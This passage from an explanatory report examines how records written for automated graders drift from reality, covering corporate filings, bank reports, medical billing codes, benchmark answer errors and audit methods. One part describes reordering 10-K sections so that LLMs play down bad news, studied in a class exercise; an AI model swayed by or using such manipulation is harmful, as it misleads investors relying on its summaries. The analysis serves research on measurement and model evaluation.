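The download logs had ended by then, so the researchers used two other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of people with computing degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. By both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced the share of negative sentences in their management discussions after 2018, compared with other companies. The management discussion is the part of the 10-K in which managers explain the results.

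This is weaker evidence than the word-list test. The comparison covers 2016 to 2019 but leaves out 2018, so 2019 is the only year after BERT's release. The researchers scored the sentences with FinBERT, a finance version of BERT described in a 2020 publication. Companies writing in 2019 could not have used that publication as a guide, although other sentiment software may have given similar scores.

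Investors' software can also analyze how executives sound. Cao and colleagues used a program to rate how positive and how excited executives sounded in 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 3,290 companies. When machine downloads of a company's filings were one standard deviation higher, its executives' voices were rated 0.28 standard deviations more positive, but less than 0.1 standard deviations more excited. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for whether earnings had beaten forecasts.

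The voice study has no equivalent of the 2011 list, so it cannot show that software caused the difference. Companies that attract machine readers may also pay for better speech coaching for other reasons. But at least one executive, Luke Ellis, has described taking coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. At the time, Ellis headed Man Group, an investment firm that itself uses AI to trade.

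### Filings written for LLMs

Many investors now ask an LLM to summarize a filing or find what has changed since last year. An LLM does not need a word list, so some of the old tricks are less useful. Chicago Booth's *AI Reads between the Lines to Discover Corporate Risk* describes research by Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev in which LLMs picked up risks that executives had only implied on earnings calls.

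Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies already write filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome facts. The evidence in the article is a class exercise at the University of Chicago. Bradford Levy's students aren't allowed to rewrite a 10-K, but they can reorder its sections to get a more favorable response from an LLM. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, so bad news placed there may affect the response less. Other students then try to write prompts that undo the bias.

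The exercise shows that a filing can mislead an LLM even when every sentence in it is unchanged, but not how often companies try this. Companies have plenty of advice on writing for LLMs, including *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from DFIN, which sells filing services.

In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 management discussions that 20 large companies filed between 2021 and 2024. One score, from 0 to 5, measured how much the text seemed to be written for machines, based on features such as keywords, structured formatting and an impersonal tone. The other measured signs of manipulation, such as cheerful language despite poor results. The first score rose steadily, and by 2024 more than 60 percent of the companies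 scored high on both.

These results are hard to interpret. A clear structure also helps human readers, and the study did not measure who or what read each filing. Bar-Hava found more signs of manipulation at companies in financial trouble, but one of those signs is cheerfulness despite poor results, which only a company with poor results can show. The two LLMs mostly agreed, which could mean the scores are sound or that both models reacted to the same surface features.

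A company may do better by staying silent than by wording its disclosures cleverly when the reader is an LLM. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models an AI that sometimes invents information unrelated to the company. A company with bad news can then benefit from keeping quiet, because investors cannot be sure whether what the AI tells them came from the company. Investors also trust moderately good news less when the AI might have invented it, so a company gains less by disclosing it. The model predicts that companies will withhold more as investors rely more on AI.

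### When an LLM drafts the filing

Companies also use AI to write. In a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, cited in CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*, nearly 60 percent of investor-relations staff said they used AI in their work. AI-drafted text can drift from what happened even if nobody is trying to please a grader.

Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from the sections of American company filings that list business risks. The number of sentences that appeared to be AI-generated rose by 38 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company. Share prices and trading volumes reacted less to these filings, which suggests that investors learned less from them.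 A rise of only 38 percent means that the detection method was already flagging many sentences before ChatGPT existed. People presumably wrote most of those, so the method may partly measure how bland the writing is.

*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive but did not seem to help managers mislead investors. Managers with the strongest reasons to mislead used less of it. Even so, a bland risk section can tell investors little without anyone meaning to deceive them.

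### Automated scoring of customer calls

Compliance staff have less freedom than people who write annual reports, because the software that checks their work usually looks for particular items. In a call center, it transcribes each conversation and checks whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity, explained a fee or avoided a forbidden promise. Some systems also rate the agent's tone of voice.

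An agent can pass the automated check by reading the fee warning too quickly for the customer to take in. The transcript is accurate, but the warning hasn't informed the customer. Agents can misreport more easily in the codes they enter after a call. If software scores those codes, an agent can enter "problem solved" for a customer who gave up.

The contact-center study of 18 LLM graders did not measure how often agents do either of these things, and much of the other material on automated call scoring comes from companies that sell it.

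### Suspicious-activity reports

American banks must tell the Treasury's financial crime agency about transactions, generally of $5,000 or more, that they suspect involve money laundering or other crimes. Monitoring software flags unusual payments, and an employee either closes each alert with a reason or files a suspicious-activity report. The agency's filing system checks that the required fields are complete, but it can't check whether the suspicion is reasonable.

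A bank that fails to report a real case may have to pay a large penalty. An unnecessary report takes only some staff time, and the law protects banks from customers who sue over one. Banks therefore have a reason to file reports they don't really believe in, a practice known as defensive filing.

Suppose that a report costs $100 to prepare. A bank that cares only about cost should file when

chance that the case is real × expected penalty for missing it > $100

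The bank has 100 alerts with a 20 percent chance of being real and 1,000 with a 2 percent chance.

| Expected penalty for missing a real case | Bank files when the chance exceeds | Reports filed | Real cases among them | Real cases per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 40 | about 4 |

The higher penalty brings in 20 more real cases, but investigators who can read only 100 reports, and cannot tell which are the strongest, will now find about 4 real cases instead of 20. This can happen even if every report is true. The written explanations could help investigators choose, but a bank protecting itself has a reason to make every case sound suspicious.

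The economist Előd Takáts developed this argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) and found that the available evidence on money-laundering enforcement was consistent with it. It is much harder to measure how well individual reports match real crimes, because investigators never follow up many reports, so nobody establishes whether those customers are guilty.

### Completeness checks on care and safety forms

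Home care workers in the United States often record their visits on a phone. Federal law requires an electronic record for most home care paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The record must include the service, the client, the worker, the date, the place, and the start and end times. Software can check that the record is complete and use the phone's location to confirm that the worker was at the house, but it cannot verify that the worker provided the care, such as helping the client wash.

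Safety inspections have a similar problem. An app may not accept a form until the inspector has answered every question about guards, exits and fire extinguishers. An inspector in a hurry can then mark everything "satisfactory" from the doorway instead of leaving blanks, which would have let the next reader see that nobody had checked.

The best measurements of this effect come from hospitals. The compulsory employment field at the New York emergency department was always filled in, but the entries were almost always useless. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, observers could confirm only about half of the examinations that emergency doctors had documented. Neither study involved care workers or safety inspectors, whose managers may check their work in other ways, but both show that a completed form can be weak evidence that anyone did the work.

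## What happens when these records train and test AI

Developers train and test AI systems on notes, codes and reports that professionals write with a score in mind. Records can serve as training text that a language model learns to imitate. A record can also supply a label, the answer a model is trained to give for an example. In a test, it can supply the reference, the answer used to judge whether the model was right.

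Suppose a hospital codes a woman as anemic after childbirth when she is not. The table shows how that false entry affects each use.

| Use | What the developer does | Effect of the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Trains a model to continue notes like hers | The model becomes likelier to write "anemia" about similar patients |
| Label | Shows a model her chart together with the code | The model learns to find anemia in similar charts |
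| Reference | Hides the code and asks a model for the diagnosis | A model that correctly finds no anemia loses a point |

A language model trained on notes learns which words usually come next, whether or not they were true of the patient. A model trained on the emergency notes that Berdahl and colleagues studied may add an ear and throat examination to a new note about abdominal pain, because doctors often added one. An ambient scribe also has the recording of the visit, which should reduce this tendency, but software that expands a few keywords into a full note has much less information about the visit.

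Similarly, a model trained on company filings that avoid the words on the finance list could learn to describe a bad year in softer language. Both examples are inferences from how language models learn. The evidence on labels and references is more direct.

### Errors with a pattern

Random mistakes in labels do little harm if there are enough examples. If tired coders miss some anemic patients and wrongly code some healthy ones, and the patients in each group have nothing else in common, the mistakes contain no pattern for the model to learn. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the related point that questions with no single best answer may be usable for training, because the noise averages out over many examples. They make poor test questions, however, because a test treats each label as the truth.

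Errors that come from writing for a grader favor whatever the grader rewards and recur in the records of the same kinds of patients. They therefore don't average out, and a model can learn them.

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 women to its maternity ward in a year. Anemia affects 400 of them, and the hospital codes all 400. A few years later it again admits 10,000 women, 400 of them with anemia, but it now codes 1,230 as anemic. The coding rates of 4.0 and 12.3 percent come from the hospitals with fast-rising rates in Wennberg and colleagues' study. The constant number of true cases is invented.

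A researcher now uses the later codes to test a detector that never makes a mistake. It flags the 400 women with anemia. All of them have the code, so its precision, the share of flagged patients whom the reference confirms, is 100 percent. But its recall, the share of coded patients whom it flags, is only 400 ÷ 1,230, or 32.5 percent. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

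F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The perfect detector scores 0.49. A second model has learned the hospital's habit of coding anyone with a slightly low blood count. It flags 1,230 women, including all 400 with anemia, and 1,000 of the 1,230 have the code.

| Model | Women flagged | F1 against the later codes | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 400 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
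| Model that copies the habit | 1,230 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

A hospital that chose between them on the test score would buy the worse one.

The example assumes that none of the 830 additional women has anemia, which is probably too harsh on real hospitals. If half of them had it, a perfect detector would flag 815 women and score 0.80, almost the same as the copier. The example also assumes that the habit is visible in the chart. If the 830 extra codes had gone to healthy women at random, the perfect detector would still score 0.49, but no other model would score higher on average. Nothing in the charts would show which healthy women had the code.

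Coding habits also differ between hospitals. If one hospital codes mild cases and another does not, two women with the same blood count get opposite labels. A model can then improve its score by recognizing which hospital a chart came from, perhaps from the template wording, and flagging more patients at the hospital that codes mild cases. This does not help a third hospital that buys the software.

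The same thing could happen at a bank that trained monitoring software on its past suspicious-activity reports. In the earlier example of defensive filing, 40 of the 1,100 reports were real cases, so about 96 percent of the customers labeled suspicious would be innocent. The software would learn more about what worries the bank than about what money laundering looks like.

### Sepsis in the codes and in the patients

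Sepsis, an infection that makes organs fail, shows how much billing codes can differ from patients' actual conditions. For years, studies based on these codes reported that sepsis was becoming much more common in the United States and less deadly. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, checked this against clinical data. They counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors had taken a blood culture, given antibiotics for at least four days (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and recorded signs of organ failure, such as a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

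| Yearly change, 2009 to 2014 | Billing codes | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Deaths in hospital among them | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Deaths or discharges to a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |

Growth of 10.3 percent a year compounds to about 63 percent over five years. The clinical figure compounds to 3 percent, though allowing for chance it could be anywhere from a fall of 11 percent to a rise of 19 percent.

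The death rates probably fell faster in the codes because hospitals were adding patients with milder cases, who were less likely to die. A model trained on these codes to predict who survives sepsis would learn that the disease was becoming less dangerous. Even counts of deaths in hospital can mislead, though a death leaves little room for interpretation, because hospitals were sending more dying patients to hospices. When the researchers counted hospice patients as well, the clinical data showed no reliable improvement.

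However, physicians who reviewed the full records of 510 hospital stays found that the codes identified only 32.3 percent of sepsis cases. Of the patients coded as having sepsis, 75.2 percent had it. So at least part of the growth in coding could have come from hospitals recording sepsis that they used to leave out.

Given these two percentages, a perfect sepsis detector tested against the codes would have a precision of 32.3 percent, since only that share of true cases has a code, and a recall of 75.2 percent. Its F1 would be 0.45, slightly worse than in the anemia example, though here the main fault is missing codes. This figure is rough because the reviewed records came from five hospitals, and the true share of cases with a code could plausibly be from 24 to 43 percent.

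The clinical criteria were also imperfect. They identified 69.7 percent of the cases the physicians found, and 70.4 percent of the patients who met the criteria had sepsis. They were better for tracking a trend because the researchers applied the same definition every year, and they left the lactate blood test out of the trend analysis because doctors were ordering it more often and would therefore have found more abnormal results.

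### A code that changed its meaning

An earlier study, *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015), followed individual codes for longer. It compared codes for organ failure with fixed clinical rules across 191,695 stays with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals between 2005 and 2013. For acute kidney failure, the rule required creatinine to reach at least 2.0 milligrams per deciliter and at least 1.5 times the patient's usual level.

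The last three rows of the table, calculated from their results, show how a program that followed the clinical rule exactly would score if researchers used that year's codes as the reference.

| Acute kidney failure | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code, per 10,000 hospital stays | 322 | 547 |
| Patients who met the clinical rule, per 10,000 | 354 | 260 |
| Precision of a program that follows the rule | 59.3% | 87.5% |
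| Recall of the same program | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| F1 of the same program | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The program does the same thing in both years, but a developer who looked only at recall would think it had become much worse, and one who looked only at precision would think it had improved.

This happened because the code had come to cover milder illness. Patients with the code in 2005 had an average creatinine rise of 1.99 milligrams per deciliter, compared with 1.49 in 2013. Training data from all nine years would therefore pair similar blood results with different labels, depending on when the patient was in hospital. Klompas and Rhee (2016) call this kind of problem "measuring a moving target with a moving measuring stick" in *Sepsis and the theory of relativity*.

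Among patients coded with severe sepsis, the average number of failing organs rose from 1.78 to 2.21 according to the codes (an increase that could be due to chance) but fell from 2.87 to 2.53 according to the clinical rules applied to the clinical data.

These findings don't prove that the new codes were false. The researchers deliberately set rules so strict that almost any doctor would agree that a patient who met them had organ failure, so many patients who fell short of the kidney rule may have had a real but milder injury. Codes for a low platelet count also rose by about 51 percent, closely matching the 50 percent rise in the clinical measure.

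The cause is only partly known. In 2007 Medicare tied hospital payment more closely to the severity of illness, and Rhee and colleagues think that this, along with doctors' wish to describe their patients better, encouraged heavier coding at the two Boston hospitals. Sepsis was also the subject of awareness campaigns and reporting rules. Strictly, only the part of the change that came from scoring and payment is record drift, but a model trained on the codes picks up all of it.

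### Medical models that learn from codes

Many researchers who build automated medical coding software use MIMIC, a collection of hospital records open to researchers. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) calls it standard practice to score such software on these records with F1 and similar measures. These measures compare the software's codes with the ones the hospital assigned at the time.

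Many of the reference codes have no support in the text the model receives, as *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out. This happens regardless of payment, because hospital coders worked from the whole chart, while the public version of MIMIC's newer edition provides discharge summaries and leaves out other documents the coders used.

This rewards guessing. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with heart failure also have a code for a kidney problem, and none of their summaries mentions it. A model that codes only what it finds in the summaries misses all 60. A model that adds the code to all 100 has a precision of 60 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.75 on that code. It has learned what this hospital usually bills for such patients, and in practice it would add 40 false diagnoses. *From Documents to Spans* warns that training on these data may teach LLMs the biases of one dataset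 instead of how to code.

Experts have marked the evidence for each code in some of the older MIMIC records. The resulting dataset, MDACE, is high quality but too small to be the only source of training data.

Developers also cannot easily tell which codes in a large dataset came from pressure to bill. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes scoring each code for how faithfully it reflects the patient, and reports that no known system does this for codes driven by billing.

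### A wrong answer key

When people judge whether a model's answers are correct, their own mistakes change its score in a predictable way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If θ is the share of answers that really are correct, *s* is the share of correct answers the judges accept and α is the share of wrong answers they accept, then the measured accuracy is

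r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time and model B 80 percent. Judges who accept 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones will score A at 86 percent and B at 77 percent. Both scores are too low, but A still ranks above B.

Now suppose that B's wrong answers use the confident, tidy phrasing the judges like, and that they accept 60 percent of them. B's score becomes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 88 percent, and it overtakes A. The formula can also be turned around to recover the true accuracy:

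θ = (r − α) ÷ (s − α)

For A, this gives (0.86 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 90 percent, which is correct. Using the same error rates for B gives 92 percent, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected score, because the judges make a different mistake with B. This correction works only if someone has measured how the judges treat each model's errors.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found mistakes of this kind in existing tests for AI models. The most common source was how the developers had built or checked the test. Some labels came from format checkers or older automatic judges, which marked an answer as right because it followed a rule, even though the rejected answer served the user better. RM-Bench, a test for models that judge answers, has pairs in which the "right" answer had to be brief and the "wrong" one is detailed but deliberately flawed. The brief answer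 can leave out so much that the flawed one is more useful.

Mistakes also spread when developers build new tests from old ones. The audit found that later tests contained errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

Tests of medical AI also contain wrong reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, and had physicians independently work out 50 of them. It concludes that Anthropic probably used the original answers when it reported results for a health-care product, and that errors in those answers can make a model look weaker than it is.

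### Humanity's Last Exam

People originally wrote most AI test questions for other purposes. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), experts had to get their questions past an automated filter that favored questions AI models failed to answer correctly.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the test. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Before submitting a question, they tried it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to get a question wrong if the answer was a word or number, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.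 Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Human reviewers and organizers then chose 2,500 for the public test. These contributors learned at once whether a question had passed and could change it and try again, unlike the paid caption writers, who never saw a grade while they worked.

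The filter cannot distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer. If the writer's answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the model is marked wrong and the question passes. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and make mistakes in 50 of the answers. The models correctly answer 800 of the 950 sound questions, leaving 150, and all 50 faulty ones pass. The share of wrong answers rises from 5 to 25 percent, even though nobody tried to game the filter.

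Later reviewers were supposed to improve the questions, but the organizers did not expect them to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

### How many of the answers are wrong

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, noticed strange answers while testing its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 it checked the text-only questions with human experts and its own AI tools, and found published evidence that directly conflicted with 29 percent of the answers (±3.7 points). The Decoder reported the finding in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, though an answer that conflicts with published evidence is not always wrong.

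One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the expected answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asked how long a sterile single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after opening. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring staff to use an ampule immediately.

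HLE's creators then ran their own check. The table compares the estimates.

| Who checked | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence directly conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after several reviews | About 18% |
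| HLE's creators | All subjects | Experts disagree after an audit | 15.4% |

Much of the gap between 29 and 18 percent therefore comes from how many people have to object. The creators say that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. They also say that some questions draw on the writers' own unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

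These points are fair, but not all of them make the lower figure more accurate. Nobody else can confirm an answer based on an unpublished experiment, even if it may be right. In their general audits, the creators also consulted the question writers, who know the subject best but would like their questions to stand. The two groups did not check exactly the same questions.

FutureHouse blames the errors on the incentive to stump the models. That is plausible, since the oganesson question looks like an attempt to trick a machine. But the incentive's share of the errors is unknown, because nobody wrote a comparison set of equally difficult questions without the filter or the prizes. Very specialized questions are hard to check, and a filter that lets faulty questions through would raise the error rate even among writers who didn't care about the money. The test's creators also say that experts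 disagree about as often over other well-known tests.

### Correcting the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,832 revised or uncertain questions had wrong answers, since some revisions changed only the explanation and many uncertain questions need a specialist whom the team did not have. Among the questions that failed the first check, 38 percent of answers in biology and medicine were invalid, while in physics and engineering the reviewers usually could not tell whether the answer was valid.

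Seven leading models from early 2026 scored 7.8 to 11.5 points higher on the corrected test than on the original. They gained about 30 to 40 points on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer.

The overall order of the seven models stayed the same, except that the corrections broke a tie. So the wrong answers mostly lowered every model's score, as random mistakes do in the formula above. But on the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. HLE's mistakes probably distorted the ranking less than the anemia codes would, because a thousand contributors made different mistakes, leaving few consistent errors for a model to copy.

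The corrections may slightly favor the models. Zhai and colleagues used several AI models' answers to help identify faulty questions, although experts made the final decisions. Rewriting an ambiguous question can also make it easier. The team works at Alibaba, which makes one of the seven models, though that model gained no more than the others.

If 18 percent of a test's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will score about 82 percent. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the published questions and answers during training. HLE's creators keep a private set of questions partly to detect this.

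### A grader trained on records written for it

Developers retrain graders as writing changes. If they train on recent records, which people wrote with the old grader in mind, the new grader learns both what it is supposed to measure and what the old one rewarded.

Suppose software flags maternity charts that seem to be missing an anemia diagnosis. Every year the hospital has 10,000 admissions and 400 true cases, and at first it codes exactly those 400. The software flags everyone who resembles last year's coded patients, plus 200 women with slightly milder blood results. Doctors accept all the flags in the first group and half of those in the second, and the developer retrains the software on the resulting records.

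| Year | Women flagged | Women coded afterward | F1 against that year's codes | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 700 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The software appears to improve each year because doctors increasingly code what it suggests, but its flags become less accurate. The numbers depend on doctors accepting half of the doubtful suggestions and on nobody removing old errors. If doctors rejected every doubtful suggestion, or if the developer trained the software on blood tests judged by a fixed rule, the number of codes would stay at 400.

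Researchers have measured several parts of this loop separately. The experiments and the company filings show that people change what they write when they know or guess what a grader wants. The sepsis and kidney studies measured codes moving away from fixed clinical definitions, and HLE-Verified measured how much wrong reference answers change model scores. Researchers also found that newer tests still use verdicts from older automatic judges as labels, which comes close to showing that one grader's preferences pass to the next.

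The remaining links are inferences. A model trained on drifted codes should reproduce the drift, since training rewards it for matching those codes, but the sepsis and kidney studies did not train any models. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) warns that AI could reinforce existing coding patterns but does not measure this effect. It is also uncertain how strongly AI suggestions change what hospitals record. The studies of sepsis, kidney failure and HLE each cover one part of the loop, and none follows a grader through repeated retraining.

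Testing coding models on claim denials could strengthen the feedback loop. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) scores its model by F1 against billing codes but recommends that future tests prioritize results such as claim denial rates and how quickly a practice can bill. It argues that coding accuracy can be subjective. Practices also care about being paid, but insurers' software now makes or influences many denial decisions. A coding model chosen for its low denial rate would learn which codes that software accepts. If an insurer then retrained its software on accepted claims, the training data would include codes the model had selected because the software accepted them.

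## Detecting distorted records and reducing the distortion

Anyone who bases payments on records, or trains AI on them, needs to know how much the records differ from what happened. The best checks compare the record with the event, but this takes a lot of work. Easier checks look for patterns that honest recording would be unlikely to produce.

### Six tests

| Test | What it needs | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
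|---|---|---|---|
| Compare records with recordings or observers | Consent, equipment and hours of review | The recording captures everything the writer relied on | Silent examinations and facts from older charts look invented |
| Re-examine cases against independent criteria | Data the writer did not produce, and criteria fixed in advance | Those data are right | Strict criteria reject mild but real cases |
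| Check whether treatment moves with diagnosis | Records of drugs, operations or hospital stays | Real cases usually get that treatment | Some patients have mild illness or refuse treatment |
| Look for values bunched at a payment threshold | Many numerical records and a known threshold | True values vary smoothly | People round numbers, sometimes to the threshold itself |
| Compare rewarded wording with similar unrewarded wording | Two lists of terms, and the date the reward began | Both would otherwise have changed alike | Writers who swap one term for another widen the gap |
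| Look for jumps when the rule or grader changes | Exact dates, and records from before and after | Nothing else changed at the same time | A new form or a new group of trainees can cause a jump |

The tests at the top provide the strongest evidence that a record is wrong, but little evidence of why. A recording can show that a doctor never examined a patient's legs, but not whether the doctor wrote "no leg swelling" to improve a score, for fear of a lawsuit or out of habit. The last two tests provide better evidence of why records changed than of whether they are wrong. The word-list comparison by Cao and colleagues is good evidence that software changed company filings, but it can't show that any filing was untrue. An investigator needs both kinds of test to show that a grader made records less accurate.

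### Recordings, observers and actors

Doctors who know that someone is watching may behave better than usual. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, avoided much of this problem by sending trained actors to pose as patients at primary care practices in New Jersey. The 59 doctors and nurse practitioners had agreed to four visits over 18 months, but did not know which patients were actors. The actors secretly recorded 217 visits, and the researchers compared each recording with the note from that visit, sorting every task they looked for into one of four groups.

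| | In the note | Not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Heard on the recording | Correct | Undocumented |
| Not heard on the recording | Fictitious | Unperformed |

Before the researchers gave any feedback, 18 percent of the tasks were "fictitious". After each visit, the researchers asked the clinicians whether they had seen an actor. The clinicians answered for 92 visits and suspected an actor in 19 of them, but these suspicions made no clear difference to the care they gave.

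Actors can portray back pain or depression but not a swollen liver, so this test suits some conditions much better than others. Filming real patients covers more conditions but requires consent. For *Lost in transcription*, researchers filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in Australia with a small camera in plain view. They chose patients by convenience, so the results may not represent the whole ward.

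Comparing notes with video of the visits can also reveal problems that quality scores miss. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* made this comparison for 49 visits to 11 clinicians at US veterans' clinics. Nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers could not verify from the recording, though some of it may have come from earlier visits. Most of the concerns that patients raised were missing from the notes. Yet the notes averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every quality item the reviewers scored except thoroughness.

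### Criteria and treatment

Most audits of medical coding only compare the bill with the patient's chart, so they check what happened less directly than a recording would. UnitedHealth, for example, faced accusations that its program of home visits to older members produced inflated diagnoses. By the company's account, an outside review found that patients' medical records supported almost 97 percent of the diagnoses from those visits (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). That suggests the visiting staff didn't invent diagnoses wholesale, but a diagnosis in the records can still be wrong.

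A reviewer who applies fixed criteria to lab results relies less on what the doctor wrote. This check works best when the reviewer does not know which diagnosis raised the payment. It fails when someone has falsified the measurements, as with the German birth weights.

Treatment data are easier to obtain for large numbers of patients. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services uses them to find suspicious diagnoses in private Medicare plans. According to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), the office's warning signs include a diagnosis of embolism (a blocked blood vessel) without a blood-thinning drug, and a diagnosis of certain cancers without surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months.

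Acute stroke suits this test especially well because it is an emergency that needs hospital treatment. HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026) identified 240,401 people for whom a doctor's record listed an acute stroke in 2020 but no hospital record did. The auditors reviewed 97 cases from a random sample. Medical records did not support the diagnosis in 93, and the plans could not find the records for the other four.

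Most of these stroke codes could be mistakes rather than inventions. HHS OIG says the right code would typically have been "history of stroke", which earns the plan nothing extra. A doctor whose patient had a stroke years ago may have picked the wrong line from a menu. The payment is still wrong, and a model trained on the codes would learn that many people have strokes without going to hospital.

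### Patterns in the totals

Suppose a payment rises when a measurement falls below 1,500. In a narrow band around that threshold, an investigator expects 100 records on each side but finds 140 below and 60 above. Chance alone would rarely produce a split more uneven than 114 to 86, so about 40 values have probably moved from above the threshold to below it. The pattern does not identify which records are false, and it can arise when none are. A factory's emissions readings, for example, could bunch just below a pollution limit because the factory runs its filters only as much as the law requires.

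A second measurement can show whether a record is distorted. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied private auditors whom factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid to measure their emissions. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, but second measurements showed that true emissions were typically higher.

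A jump in scores when the grader changes is harder to interpret, because the records may have changed too. Suppose notes averaged 70 points last year and average 78 this year under a new version of the software. If the new version gives last year's notes an average of 75, the new software accounts for 5 points of the rise and changes in the notes account for the other 3. A hospital can make this comparison only if it has kept the old notes. Introducing the grader on some wards a few months before others would also help to separate its effect from that of new staff or new guidance.

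### A small audit

A hospital has 10,000 records from the past year. An auditor draws 200 at random, compares each with independent evidence, and finds that 30 contain an unsupported statement. The estimated rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent.

Another 200 records would give a slightly different answer. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

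The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 10 to 20 percent, so the hospital probably has between 1,000 and 2,000 unsupported records. Basing any repayment on the lower figure makes overpaying less likely.

The interval accounts for chance in which records were sampled, but not for the auditor's mistakes. Suppose the auditor rejects 15 percent of the sampled records, but catches only 80 percent of unsupported records and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones. The formula for correcting judges' errors then gives a true rate of (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 13 percent. A hospital can estimate the auditor's error rates by having a second auditor examine some of the same records more thoroughly.

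The 30 "unsupported" records also have different faults. Perhaps 12 are true but badly documented, 10 are matters of judgment and 8 are false. The estimated rate of false records is then 4 percent, with an interval of about 2 to 8 percent. The count misses selectively worded records, because every statement in them has support. To find them, the auditor has to start from the event and list what the record should have included.

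A single audit cannot show that the grader caused the faults. The hospital also needs a comparison audit, either from before it introduced the grader or from similar wards without it, and both audits need larger samples. A fall in the share of faulty records from 15 to 10 percent between two audits of 200 records each could easily be due to chance. Each audit would need about 680 records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size.

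### Choosing which records to audit

The error rate depends heavily on where the auditors look, as three official audits of private Medicare plans show.

| Audit | Cases sampled | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| One Humana contract, 2015 | Any diagnoses that raised payment | 203 of 1,525 (13%) |
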